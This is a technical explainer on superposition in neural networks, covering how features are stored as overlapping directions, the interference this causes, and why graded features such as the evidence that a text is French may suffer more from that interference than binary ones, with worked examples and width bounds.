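# Superposition and the representation of graded features in neural networks

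## Features, directions and interference

A feature is a property of the input that a neural network represents, such as that a text mentions a dog or is in French. Its value indicates whether, or how strongly, the property is present. In superposition, a network stores features in overlapping directions from which their values can still be recovered. Overlap lets a layer hold more features than it has dimensions, but it also causes interference, meaning that a reading of one feature picks up part of the values of others. Interference may be a bigger problem for features that vary by degree than for those that are simply present or absent, because a small error in the reading can be mistaken for a small amount of the feature.

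### Features as directions

Each layer of a neural network transforms its input into a list of m numbers, called the activation vector, where m is the layer's number of dimensions. A language model produces one such vector for every token (a word or a piece of a word) at every layer. One can picture the vector as an arrow in a space with m axes.

The definition of a feature is not settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several. They found "any function of the input" too broad, since it includes mixtures such as cat-plus-car alongside cat and car. They found "any property that humans understand" too narrow, since a network that predicts protein folding might rely on a chemical structure that nobody has yet described. They instead defined a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they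 conceded that this is slightly circular. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) use the broad definition, which is enough for a counting argument. They count any function that assigns a real number to each text as a feature, whether or not any model computes it.

The standard hypothesis about storage, the linear representation hypothesis, gives each feature a direction of its own. The activation vector h is then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the current value of its feature:

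h = f1 w1 + f2 w2 + ... + fd wd

Here d is the number of features, f1 is the value of the first feature and w1 is its direction, a vector of m numbers. If a text is in French (value 1) and has a mildly angry tone (value 0.3), the activation vector includes the French direction multiplied by 1 and the anger direction multiplied by 0.3. The activation vector is a linear function of the feature values, though those values can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text.

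The main argument for this additive model is that networks consist largely of multiplications and additions. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step. There is also some direct evidence. In word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, taking "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) calls the evidence slim but cites a case from a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. At first, researchers could read the board from the network's activations only with nonlinear probes (simple models trained to read a named property from activations). Later work found a linear representation in which the features were "this square belongs to the player to move" and "this square belongs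 to the opponent", rather than the black and white that the first researchers had looked for. Whether a representation is linear therefore depends on what one takes the features to be.

To read the value of feature i, the simplest method is to take the dot product of h with the direction wi, that is, to multiply the matching entries and add up the results. For directions of length 1 this yields

wi · h = fi + (the sum, over every other feature j, of (wi · wj) fj)

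The first term is the desired value, and the sum is the interference. The interference is zero when the directions are mutually perpendicular, because their dot products are zero.

A feature can be read out along a different direction from the one along which it was written. Garg and colleagues separate a feature's representation vector from its probe vector, and give the example of two features, "cat" and "happy", whose representation vectors point in partly similar directions. Both values can still be read perfectly if the cat probe is orthogonal to the happy representation vector and the happy probe is orthogonal to the cat representation vector. When the number of features, d, exceeds the number of dimensions, m, no choice of linear probes can cancel the interference between all pairs of features at once.

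### Why directions overlap, and what superposition requires

A space with m dimensions has room for at most m directions at right angles to one another, so with more features than that, some pair must overlap. For example, if five directions of length 1 are spaced evenly in a plane, like the corners of a pentagon, each has a dot product of about 0.31 with its two neighbours and about −0.81 with the other two. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives the general bound. For d directions of length 1, the squared dot products summed over all ordered pairs of different directions come to at least d(d − m)/m. The pentagon's total equals this bound, 7.5, so no other arrangement of five directions in a plane has a smaller total.

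Pairs of features can overlap less in wider layers. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, for example, a related bound in the survey requires only that some pair overlap by at least 0.03. But there are many pairs, and the bound on the total implies that an average feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to at least 9. If the directions attain this minimum, with the overlap spread evenly and its signs effectively random, then 20 other features present at value 1 typically cause interference of about 0.13 on a given readout, against a signal of 1. If all 9,999 others are present at that value, the interference is about 3 and the signal is lost. Accounts of superposition therefore rely heavily on features being sparse, meaning zero on most inputs.

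Elhage and colleagues used "superposition" for any representation with more features than dimensions. That count alone does not settle whether the values are of any use afterwards, so a sharper definition helps. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, set two conditions for a set of features to be in superposition:

1. Overlap: the direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero dot product with the direction of at least one other.
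2. Recoverability: a decoder exists that recovers the value of every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance.

They measure recovery by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. They call superposition linear if a linear decoder (a weighted sum plus a constant) meets the tolerance for a feature, and non-linear if only a non-linear decoder does.

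Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two yes-or-no features in a single dimension. One feature adds 1 to the activation and the other subtracts 1, so h = f1 − f2. A decoder with a ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, reads the first feature from the positive part of h and the second from the negative part. It errs only when both features are present, because they cancel and h is 0, just as when neither is present. R² for both features is about 0.95 if each is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, and about 0.57 if each is present on 30%. At a tolerance of 0.1, the features are therefore in superposition at 5% but, with this decoder, not at 30%, although their directions are the same.

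Interference can also be helpful. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to compress and rebuild lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, so the presence of "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". Since the two words tend to occur together, this increase usually moved the reading closer to the correct value.

### Polysemantic neurons

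In this literature, a neuron is one entry of the activation vector at a point where the network applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they activate for several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis is one explanation for polysemanticity, but people often treat the two as the same thing.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with the first feature along the axis of neuron 1 and the second along the axis of neuron 2. Each neuron then carries one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, the first feature lies along (0.71, 0.71) and the second along (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now vary with both features, and someone who inspected them one at a time would call them polysemantic. But the directions are still at right angles, so their dot product is zero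 and a weighted sum of the two neurons returns either feature's value exactly. Because the features don't overlap, there is no superposition. The same can hold in larger layers, where every neuron may take part in representing every input, as Elhage and colleagues point out, while the layer holds no more features than it has dimensions.

A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence for superposition. Examining one neuron can establish that it is polysemantic, but Gurnee and colleagues observe that a conclusive case for superposition requires identifying more features than there are neurons. Polysemanticity is somewhat stronger evidence in neurons than elsewhere in the network. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives features some reason to line up with single neurons and makes it more surprising when they do not. That reason is missing in the residual stream,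 the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output.

A network can also save neurons through what Olah (2023) calls composition, which involves no overlap. His example, in *Distributed Representations*, is a set of sixteen objects, four shapes in each of four colours. Eight neurons can represent them all, one for each shape and one for each colour. Four on-off neurons could also label all sixteen objects, since four binary digits have sixteen combinations, but this code works for only one object at a time. He argues that the two strategies compete. Features that may occur in any combination need about one dimension each, while features that exclude one another can be packed far more densely.

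The idea of superposition came from two lines of research. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) showed in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* that the embedding of a word with several meanings holds those meanings in linear superposition. They could approximately recover the meanings with sparse coding, which represents each data point as a sum of a few elements from a large set. Elhage and colleagues know of no earlier reference to superposition in artificial networks. Meanwhile, researchers studying single neurons kept finding polysemantic ones, and supposed that the activity of other neurons determined which meaning applied. This idea grew into the superposition hypothesis within circuits research, which *Zoom In* (2020) introduced. The toy models of 2022 then showed superposition arising in small trained networks whose features the experimenters knew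 because they had created them.

### Features that are a matter of degree

Gurnee and colleagues sort features into binary, categorical and continuous ones. Whether the phrase "social security" is present is a binary feature. Whether an object is blue, red or yellow is a categorical feature, which is equivalent to a set of binary features with exactly one on, so it needs no separate treatment. An object's height is a continuous feature. The term "graded" is broader than "continuous" because it also covers a case that looks binary from outside.

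Height is a graded feature because objects come in all heights, so a network that represents height has to encode a number. Prieto and colleagues call such a feature value-coding, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations approximates a real-valued quantity. They trained a small network to predict which compass quadrant one American city lies in relative to another, then fitted a linear probe to the coordinates of some of the cities. On held-out cities, the probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.98.

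Unlike a height, whether a text is French has only two possible values, leaving mixed texts aside, but the evidence for it comes in degrees. A text that opens with "Restaurant" might be French or English, a following "de la" makes French more likely, and after two sentences there is hardly any doubt. Along the way, the network may hold a value that represents how strongly the cues so far favour French. An error in a represented height misstates the height by that amount, whereas an error in the evidence for French may be harmless once the evidence is strong, since a later layer may need only a yes or a no.

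The claim tested here concerns this second kind of graded feature and comes from the appendix to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. Gurnee and colleagues first argue that continuous features suffer more from interference than binary ones. A low reading along a feature's direction might come from a small value of that feature or a large value of another feature with an overlapping direction. The ambiguity is slight for a binary feature because it never takes small nonzero values.

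A neuron can detect a fixed word sequence such as "social security" just by combining the current token with the previous one, with a wide gap between its lowest activation when the phrase is present and its highest when it is absent. Such sequences are also mutually exclusive. Whether a text is in French, by contrast, may depend on "many tiny pieces of evidence", with no clear boundary between yes and no. Models may therefore treat such a concept as a continuous variable tied to the probability that it is present, which would make it harder to store in superposition.

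Gurnee and colleagues argue for this claim in an appendix but do not test it directly. They support it by comparing two sets of toy models. In those of Elhage and colleagues, where a feature is usually zero and otherwise takes any value between 0 and 1, two dimensions tended to hold no more than five features, with considerable interference. Later toy models fitted significantly more binary features into two dimensions with little penalty. But those binary features were memorised examples, which never occur together, so the difference may be due to mutual exclusion rather than to the type of value, as Gurnee and colleagues note. Their own experiments probed seven language models, of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features, all framed as yes-or-no questions.

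The same appendix also describes a case where the argument from continuous features might not apply. When a model has to accumulate many small pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a text is Python code, a neuron's nonlinearity might push the total close to yes or no, making the stored value nearly binary. The claim could therefore fail either because the stored value does not stay graded or because graded values tolerate overlap better than the appendix supposes.

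## How many weak cues add up to one graded value

A network has to combine many weak cues to judge whether a text is French, because each cue shifts the odds only slightly. The word "de", for example, also appears in Spanish and Portuguese, and French names appear in English newspapers.

### Adding log-odds

The odds of a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Under Bayes's rule, a new cue multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the cue in French text divided by its probability in other text. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each cue adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the log-odds. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) traces this method to Alan Turing's wartime work at Bletchley Park and to the statistician I. J. Good, who developed it as the "weight of evidence".

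For cues x1 to xn, with natural logarithms:

log-odds after the cues = ln[P(French) / P(not French)] + (the sum, over every cue i, of ln[P(xi | French) / P(xi | not French)])

The first term is the prior log-odds, which reflects how common French text is. Each term in the sum is the log-likelihood ratio of one cue.

This version assumes that the cues are conditionally independent. Among French texts, and separately among other texts, the presence of one cue must not make another more or less likely. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) derives a more general rule without this assumption by conditioning each cue's likelihood on all the cues before it. The log-odds are still a sum, but the contribution of "la" now depends on whether "de" came just before it. If the cues are conditionally independent, each has a fixed weight, and a single neuron can do the calculation.

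The weighted sum that a neuron computes, plus a constant called the bias, is its pre-activation, the value to which it applies its nonlinear function. Suppose a neuron receives 25 cues, each with the value 1 if present and 0 if absent, and each cue appears in 60% of French texts and 40% of other texts. A present cue should add ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, and an absent cue should subtract the same amount. Weights of 0.811 and a bias of −10.14 achieve this if French and other texts are equally common. With k cues present, the pre-activation is then

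0.811k − 10.14

With 13 cues present, the log-odds that the text is French are 0.41, or a probability of 60%. With 15 present, they are 2.03, or 88%. If only one text in twenty is French, the bias has to fall by a further 2.94, and 15 cues then give a probability of 29%.

### Two overlapping curves

French texts contain 15 of the 25 cues on average, but some contain 11 and others 19. With equal priors, their log-odds form a bell curve centered on 2.03 with a standard deviation of 1.99. The log-odds of other texts form a curve of the same shape centered on −2.03. The curves overlap so much that a plot of a collection that is half French and half not would show one broad hump with a flat top. A classifier that labels a text French whenever its log-odds are above zero gets about 15% of texts wrong.

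More cues help because the distance between the curves grows in proportion to the number of cues, while their width grows only with its square root:

| Cues | Mean log-odds in French text | Standard deviation | Texts misclassified | Texts with a probability between 10% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 15% | 56% |
| 100 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 2% | 6% |
| 400 | 32.4 | 7.9 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

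Real cues help less than independent ones because they are correlated. An English article about Paris may contain a dozen French names, all because of its subject. If every pair of cues has a correlation of ρ, both among French texts and among other texts, then n cues are roughly as useful as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.05, 100 cues are as useful as about 17 independent ones, and the error rate rises from 2% to about 20%. No number of such cues would be more useful than 20 independent ones.

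Correlation also makes the simple sum overstate the evidence. A total of 8.1 would mean odds of about 3,300 to 1 if the cues were independent, but with 100 cues at this correlation it means odds of only about 4 to 1. A neuron can correct for this by using smaller weights. It can't recover the information lost to correlation, so even a long text may leave the network with a value in the doubtful range.

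### Why "social security" leaves a gap

A neuron can detect the phrase "social security" from two inputs, one that is 1 when the previous word is "social" and one that is 1 when the current word is "security". With weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5, the pre-activation is 0.5 if both words are present, −0.5 if only one is, and −1.5 if neither is. A ReLU turns these values into 0.5 for the phrase and 0 for everything else. There are no values in between because a missing word rules out the phrase.

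Gurnee and colleagues examined three neurons in the same layer of a trained model that each responded more strongly to "social security" than to pairs containing only one of the two words. Unrelated phrases also activated these neurons, sometimes more strongly than "social security" did. But the unrelated phrases differed from neuron to neuron, so when the researchers added the three activations together, the totals for "social security" were almost completely separated from those for every other combination they observed. Each neuron already showed a gap between "social security" and the pairs sharing one of its words, and adding the activations widened it, whereas the cues for French produce a gap only when they are added together.

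French is graded because of the evidence available, and other languages can be much easier to detect. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) trained classifiers to identify about 200 languages from the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. They measured accuracy by F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Thai scored 0.99 or 1.00 at every layer, probably because it was the only language in the dataset written in the Thai script. Hindi, which shares the Devanagari script with several other languages in the dataset, scored no more than 0.77.

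### When the value becomes nearly binary again

Abundant evidence removes most doubtful cases, but it doesn't by itself limit the log-odds to two fixed values. The log-odds of French texts vary more in absolute terms with 400 cues than with 25. The probability does become nearly binary, because log-odds of 20 and 40 both mean near-certainty.

To store something close to a yes or a no, the network therefore needs a function that saturates, flattening out at both high and low inputs. The sigmoid, which converts log-odds to probabilities, does this. A ReLU flattens only the negative side, so one ReLU neuron would give most non-French texts a value of exactly zero while French texts kept their varied positive values. The GELU, a smoothed ReLU used in the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, has the same limitation. A later layer can flatten both ends by subtracting one ReLU neuron's output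 from another's. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is 0 for negative x, rises to 1, and stays there.

Averaging can also produce a nearly binary value. Transformer language models move information between tokens through attention, which takes weighted averages. In the French example, the average contribution per cue is 0.081 in French text and −0.081 in other text, regardless of the text's length. The standard deviation around these averages falls from 0.079 with 25 cues to 0.020 with 400, so the values cluster more tightly around two points as the number of cues grows.

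But an average discards the amount of evidence. A text with 3 of 5 cues has the same average as one with 240 of 400, though the log-odds are 0.41 in the first case and 32 in the second. The network can recover the log-odds from the average only if it also has a count of the cues.

### Averages and counts in small trained models

A model can express the right degree of confidence in its output without storing that degree earlier, since the last few operations might produce it. Finding a direction for a concept does not show that the model stores a degree either. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a common formal definition of linear representation identifies a concept with a direction along which the concept becomes more likely. The definition does not specify strength, because any positive multiple of the direction also satisfies it.

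In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) found a case where the output is more finely graded than the stored value. They trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three symbols. One symbol represents a cause with two possible values, and the other two represent effects, each of which matches the cause with probability p. The symbols appear in random order, and p is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the set of symbols in use. After seeing one effect, an ideal predictor assigns the matching cause value log-odds of λ = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.39 when p is 0.8. The log-odds are 2λ after two effects that agree and 0 after two that disagree.

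The models' outputs came close to these values, but the activations immediately after attention did not contain them, because attention had averaged the two symbols roughly equally. A second effect that agreed with the first therefore left the stored belief unchanged, and one that disagreed returned it to zero. For a given p, the stored belief had only three values: one for evidence in favor, one for evidence against, and one for a balance between them.

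The doubling came from the final LayerNorm, a step that rescales the activation vector to a standard size before the output. Besides the belief, the vector contains information about which symbols have appeared. When attention averages two different symbols, this information partly cancels, which makes the vector shorter. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which magnifies the belief.

Mohammadpour and Franke also tested combinations of two effects for which they had withheld the correct prediction during training. For these combinations, the shortening was only 67% as large as usual, and the output fell short of 2λ. When they moved the activation along the belief direction, the predictions for both the cause and the remaining effect changed approximately as Bayes's rule requires. The direction thus functions as a belief about the cause, but the models store mostly the sign of the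 evidence along it, and the amount of evidence enters at the readout.

Other small models do store a graded average together with a count. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies transformers trained on walks across a grid. In one representative model, the attention head gave nearly equal weight to all earlier steps. The activations after attention linearly encoded the logarithm of the number of steps, along with each of the walker's two coordinates divided by the number of steps. Later operations could recover the coordinates themselves from these values. The values are graded, but they describe a path rather than a belief about a yes-or-no fact.

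For beliefs proper, the evidence from small models is mainly about outputs. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compares the uncertainty in transformers' predictions with the exact Bayesian answer. On one task, the two almost matched at the training length of 20 steps, and the error grew gradually at 30 and 50 steps. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer can compute an approximately Bayesian prediction from an activation vector that is a sum of one vector per hypothesis, each multiplied by that hypothesis's probability. The proof does not show that trained models store degrees of belief this way.

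### Confidence in larger models

The additive rule also describes the outputs of full-sized language models quite well. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example answers in the style of a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured the probability that its next answer would fit the persona. In some runs they also steered the model by adding a multiple of a fixed vector to its activations. They fitted the formula

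log-odds = am + b + γN^(1 − α)

where N is the number of examples, m is the strength of the steering and b is the prior log-odds. The constants a, γ and α come from the fit. If α were 0, every example would add the same amount. A positive α makes later examples count for less, as redundant cues would, although Bigelow and colleagues chose this form because earlier studies had observed power laws. On steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities.

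This is primarily evidence of a graded output, and the formula describes averages over many prompts better than individual responses. The steering results hint at a stored belief, because equal steps along the vector changed the log-odds by roughly equal amounts. But this held only within a limited range, and steering usually worked in only one or a few layers. Steering had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues do not establish where or how the models store the belief.

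Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, varied the strength of the evidence directly. They tested models that accept images on pairs of options, such as two patches of different contrast, and made the difference easier or harder to see. A language model gives each possible next token a score called a logit, and the difference between the logits of two answers equals the log-odds of one answer against the other. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the logit difference changed steadily with the strength of the evidence. Among images of equal difficulty, it also predicted which answers were correct.

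As the images became easier, the logit difference grew on correct answers but shrank on wrong ones. A noisy internal measure of the evidence would produce this pattern, because when noise causes a mistake on an easy image, it has usually pushed the measure only just past the boundary. Kumaran and colleagues infer this internal variable from the outputs and do not locate it in the activations.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used linear probes to read a model's confidence from its activations. Just before the answer, the probes explained up to 58% of the variance in a calibrated measure of confidence and up to 39% of the variance in the confidence the model stated in words. At the end of the question, before the answer options appeared, they explained almost none of the variance. The activations therefore contain a graded value that forms while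 the model processes the options. Of the experiments on large models described here, this one gives the clearest evidence that a model stores a degree of confidence, though the confidence is about its own answers rather than properties of a text.

### The language of a text

The language of a text is a natural test case for weak cues, but most studies measure only how accurately a classifier can identify it. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that, in six models, probe accuracy rose by about 76 percentage points within the first transformer layer and then stayed above 90%. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) finds that language information weakens in the middle layers. Martins and Dunn found little weakening, with average F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.91 at every layer. These results don't show whether the stored value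 is graded, because a value with only two levels could produce the same results.

Martins and Dunn collected 70 strings that are correct in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). They averaged the activations over each string and compared the result with the average for each language. In most layers, the averages for these ambiguous strings lay between the Portuguese and Spanish clusters. Adding a clearly Portuguese or Spanish sentence before a string changed the string's own activations, and Portuguese sentences had the larger effect.

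This looks like a graded value that responds to context, but the intermediate positions may have other explanations. An average over tokens could fall between the clusters because some tokens look Portuguese and others Spanish, even if no token has an intermediate value. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) notes a common concern that such methods may confuse language with script, tokenization or subject area. Script is less of a problem here because Spanish and Portuguese share an alphabet. Subject area is harder to rule out, since the strings came from news sites and the language averages from parliamentary proceedings.

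Martins and Dunn also conclude that later layers lean towards Spanish, but their counts support this only weakly. At layer 8, 77% of the ambiguous strings were still closest to the Portuguese average. At the final layer, 68% were closest to the French average, although none of them could be French. Distance from these averages evidently does not reliably measure the probability the model assigns to each language.

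Gurnee and colleagues found a single neuron that responds to French text and also to French names in other text. The responses to names would be errors if the neuron detected French text, but they would be expected if it kept a running total of French cues. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, 2023) studied a neuron in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model that separates German from English with an F1 score of 0.97. They used a single threshold on its activation and did not test whether the activation increases with the number of German cues or tracks the probability that the text is German.

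## How overlapping directions blur a graded value

The activation vector that encodes how French a text is also encodes many other features along overlapping directions, so a later layer's reading of Frenchness includes some interference from them. The more precise the reading has to be, the less interference the layer can tolerate.

### What a linear readout returns

Shi and colleagues write the readout in a more general form, with a separate probe vector vi for each feature and a term r for the part of the activation vector that no feature accounts for, such as noise:

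vi · h = (vi · wi) fi + (the sum, over every other feature j, of (vi · wj) fj) + vi · r

The first term is the signal, the sum is the cross-talk (another name for interference), and the last term is the residual.

A later layer can easily correct errors in the signal term. If vi · wi is 0.9 rather than 1, every signal comes out 10% too low, and a larger weight can compensate. Cross-talk varies with the other features in the text, so no fixed weight can undo it. It corrupts the absolute level of a reading but leaves some comparisons intact. If two texts differ only in how strongly they express anger, the cross-talk in the anger reading is the same for both, so the difference between the readings is correct up to a constant factor.

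### Two overlapping features

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish alternating interference, where one of two overlapping features is present and the other is absent, from simultaneous interference, where both are present. If the features are independent and each is present with probability p, alternating interference has probability 2p(1 − p) and simultaneous interference has probability p². At p = 5%, alternating interference occurs on 9.5% of inputs and simultaneous interference on 0.25%, so nearly all interference between sparse features is alternating.

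Suppose features A and B have directions of length 1 with a dot product of 0.3, and the network reads A along A's direction. The reading is then the value of A plus 0.3 times the value of B. If both features are binary, only four readings are possible: 0 when neither is present, 0.3 when only B is, 1 when only A is, and 1.3 when both are. A reading of 0.3 is easy to dismiss because A never takes that value, and any cutoff between 0.3 and 1 correctly separates the cases where A is present from those where it is absent.

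If A is graded, a reading of 0.3 could mean that A is present at 0.3 and B is absent, that A is absent and B is fully present, or something in between. This ambiguity mainly affects low values. Suppose the two features are equally common, rarely occur together, and take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability when present. Readings of A are then spread evenly from 0 to 0.3 when only B is present, and from 0 to 1 when only A is present. A reading of 0.2 is therefore 3.3 times as likely to come from B, so the probability that A is present is about 23%. The estimate of A with the smallest expected squared error is about 0.05, although the true value is almost certainly either 0 or 0.2. Readings above 0.3 are much more reliable evidence of A, since B alone cannot produce them.

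With two features in two dimensions, a separate probe vector removes the problem, as in the earlier example of "cat" and "happy". Subtracting 0.3 times the reading of B from the reading of A leaves 0.91 times the value of A, with nothing from B. This remedy fails when features outnumber dimensions. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, which add up to zero. Activating all three features equally then produces the same activation vector as activating none, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

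If the three features are binary, this is the only pair of inputs that collide. Graded values produce many more collisions, because adding the same amount to all three features never changes the activation vector. For example, the values 0.3, 0 and 0 give the same vector as 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. If the values are never negative, one input in every colliding pair has all three features active, so sparsity makes collisions rare but doesn't rule them out.

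### Noise from many features

With thousands of features, the cross-talk in a reading is a sum of many small overlaps. The dot product of two random unit vectors in m dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√m. If k other features are active at strength 1, their cross-talk has a standard deviation of √(k/m). With 20 other active features and 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, this is about 0.16.

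For a binary feature with a cutoff at 0.5, the cross-talk must exceed 3.1 standard deviations to cause an error. Now suppose the feature is graded and a later layer needs to distinguish strengths of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. An error of 0.05, or 0.31 standard deviations, is enough to make the nearest level the wrong one. Rounding to the nearest level gives the right answer only about a quarter of the time for levels inside the range. To restore the margin of 3.1 deviations, the noise has to shrink by a factor of ten, and since it falls with the square root of the width, the layer has to be a hundred times as wide:

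| Levels to distinguish | Spacing | Width for a margin of 3.1 deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 768 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3,072 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 12,288 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 76,800 |

At the original width, the same precision would require an average of only 0.2 other active features instead of 20. Trained networks can do better than random directions by keeping apart the directions of features that often occur together, but a network that packs in many features can't do this for every pair.

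Reading thousands of binary features at once can produce many false positives. With a margin of 3.1 standard deviations, an absent feature reads above 0.5 about once in a thousand cases. If the layer stores 10,000 features and 20 are present, about ten absent features will read as present, so about a third of the features detected are spurious. Raising the cutoff to 0.65 reduces this to about 0.3 false positives per input, but also misses about 0.3 of the features that are present. The higher cutoff works for a binary feature because it has no values between 0 and 1. For a graded feature, a cutoff at 0.65 would discard most of the scale.

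Raw readings can have a low R² even when features are sparse. Suppose each of the 10,000 features is binary and present on 0.2% of inputs, so that 20 are active on average. Each feature then has a variance of only 0.002, while the interference has a variance of 0.026. This gives the raw reading an R² of about −12, far worse than always guessing the average. Most of the total squared error comes from small errors on the many inputs where the feature is absent.

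No linear decoder can do much better. Shi and colleagues show that for independent features of equal variance, the total squared error of any linear readout is at least d − m times that variance. However sparse the features are, their average R² is therefore at most m/d, or 0.08 in this example. In the earlier case of two features stored in opposite directions in one dimension, the best linear decoder recovers exactly half the variance of each. The average R² can exceed m/d when features vary together, since they may vary along fewer directions than there are features.

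Binary features can avoid this problem by using a cutoff, because the reading only has to fall on the correct side of it. Graded features can also benefit if another part of the network establishes that the feature is present. In this example, if strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the raw reading would have an R² of about 0.7 on inputs where the feature is present, which is enough to tell strong from weak but not 0.4 from 0.5.

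### Features that are almost always on

These calculations assume that few features are active at a time, but a graded feature can easily violate this. For example, if a network stores the log-odds that a text is French, the value is almost never zero, because English texts have negative log-odds.

Suppose a dense feature is nonzero on 80% of inputs and overlaps a sparse feature that is present on 5%. If they are independent, alternating interference occurs on 77% of inputs, compared with 9.5% for two independent features that are each present on 5%. The dense feature disturbs the reading of the sparse one on 80% of inputs, whether or not the sparse feature is present, while the sparse feature disturbs the reading of the dense one on only 5%.

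How often a feature is on is not quite the right measure of this harm, however. A feature that always had the value 0.5 would shift every reading by a constant amount, which a later layer could subtract. What matters is how much the feature varies. For independent features, the variance of the cross-talk in the reading of feature i is

the sum, over every other feature j, of (vi · wj)² × variance of fj

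A dense feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, about 40 times that of a binary feature present on 0.2% of inputs. With random directions, 240 such dense features would add as much noise as all 10,000 sparse features. A network can reduce this noise by keeping dense features out of shared directions, or by making them sparse before storing them, for instance by using a ReLU to set negative log-odds to zero.

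### What a finer reading costs

The noise calculation describes typical inputs, so a few unlucky combinations of features can still produce large errors. Garg and colleagues ask for a guarantee that covers every combination. They allow at most k nonzero features per input, each with a value between −1 and 1, and require a linear readout to return the value of every feature, including the absent ones, with an error below ε. They prove that a width of order

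k² log d / ε²

is enough. The logarithm means that the number of features can grow exponentially with the width, as long as k and ε stay fixed.

The proof limits every overlap to less than ε/k, so that k active features can't cause an error as large as ε, even if all their contributions have the same sign. It then shows that enough directions with such small overlaps exist. Garg and colleagues set each of the m entries of each direction to +1/√m or −1/√m at random. The probability that two such directions overlap by more than μ is at most 2e^(−mμ²/2). There are fewer than d²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is below d²e^(−mμ²/2). Once m is larger than 4 ln(d)/μ², this probability is less than 1, so some choice of directions must keep every overlap within μ. Setting μ to ε/k gives the bound.

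Guaranteeing accuracy for every combination of active features requires much more width than performing well on typical inputs. With k active features, errors with random signs partly cancel and their sum grows as √k, but in the worst case they all have the same sign and the sum grows as k. For 20 active features and a tolerance of 0.5, the proof requires about 59,000 dimensions to store 10,000 features, more than if each feature had its own dimension. The construction saves dimensions only for much larger collections, such as a billion features, which would need about 133,000.

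Finer gradations require a smaller tolerance ε. To distinguish levels spaced 0.1 apart, the error has to stay below 0.05, and a billion features then require about 13 million dimensions, a hundred times as many as at a tolerance of 0.5. The noise calculation gives the same hundredfold increase because in both cases the required width grows with the inverse square of the error.

Most of this width is necessary however the directions are chosen. Garg and colleagues also prove that, for fixed ε, the layer needs a width of order (k²/log k) × log(d/k). The proof starts from a table of the responses of every probe vector to every representation vector. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank can't exceed the number of dimensions. If the layer is too narrow, the low rank forces large entries off the diagonal within every sizeable group of features. By a counting argument, some probe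 then responds too strongly to 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so activating k of the corresponding features together pushes the error past ε. The explicit bound in the proof also grows roughly as 1/ε², so finer gradation requires a wider layer for any linear readout. This bound holds only for ε above about 2.2k^(3/2)/√d, or 0.006 in the example with a billion features.

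For binary features, where the readout only has to determine whether each feature is present, using a separate cutoff for each, Garg and colleagues find a lower bound of the same order in k and d, provided k is less than √d. In this theory, a small ε doesn't increase the width that binary features need, but that width still grows almost with the square of the number of active features. Nonlinear decoders from compressed sensing, which search for a sparse set of features that explains the activation vector, can work with a width only about proportional to k.

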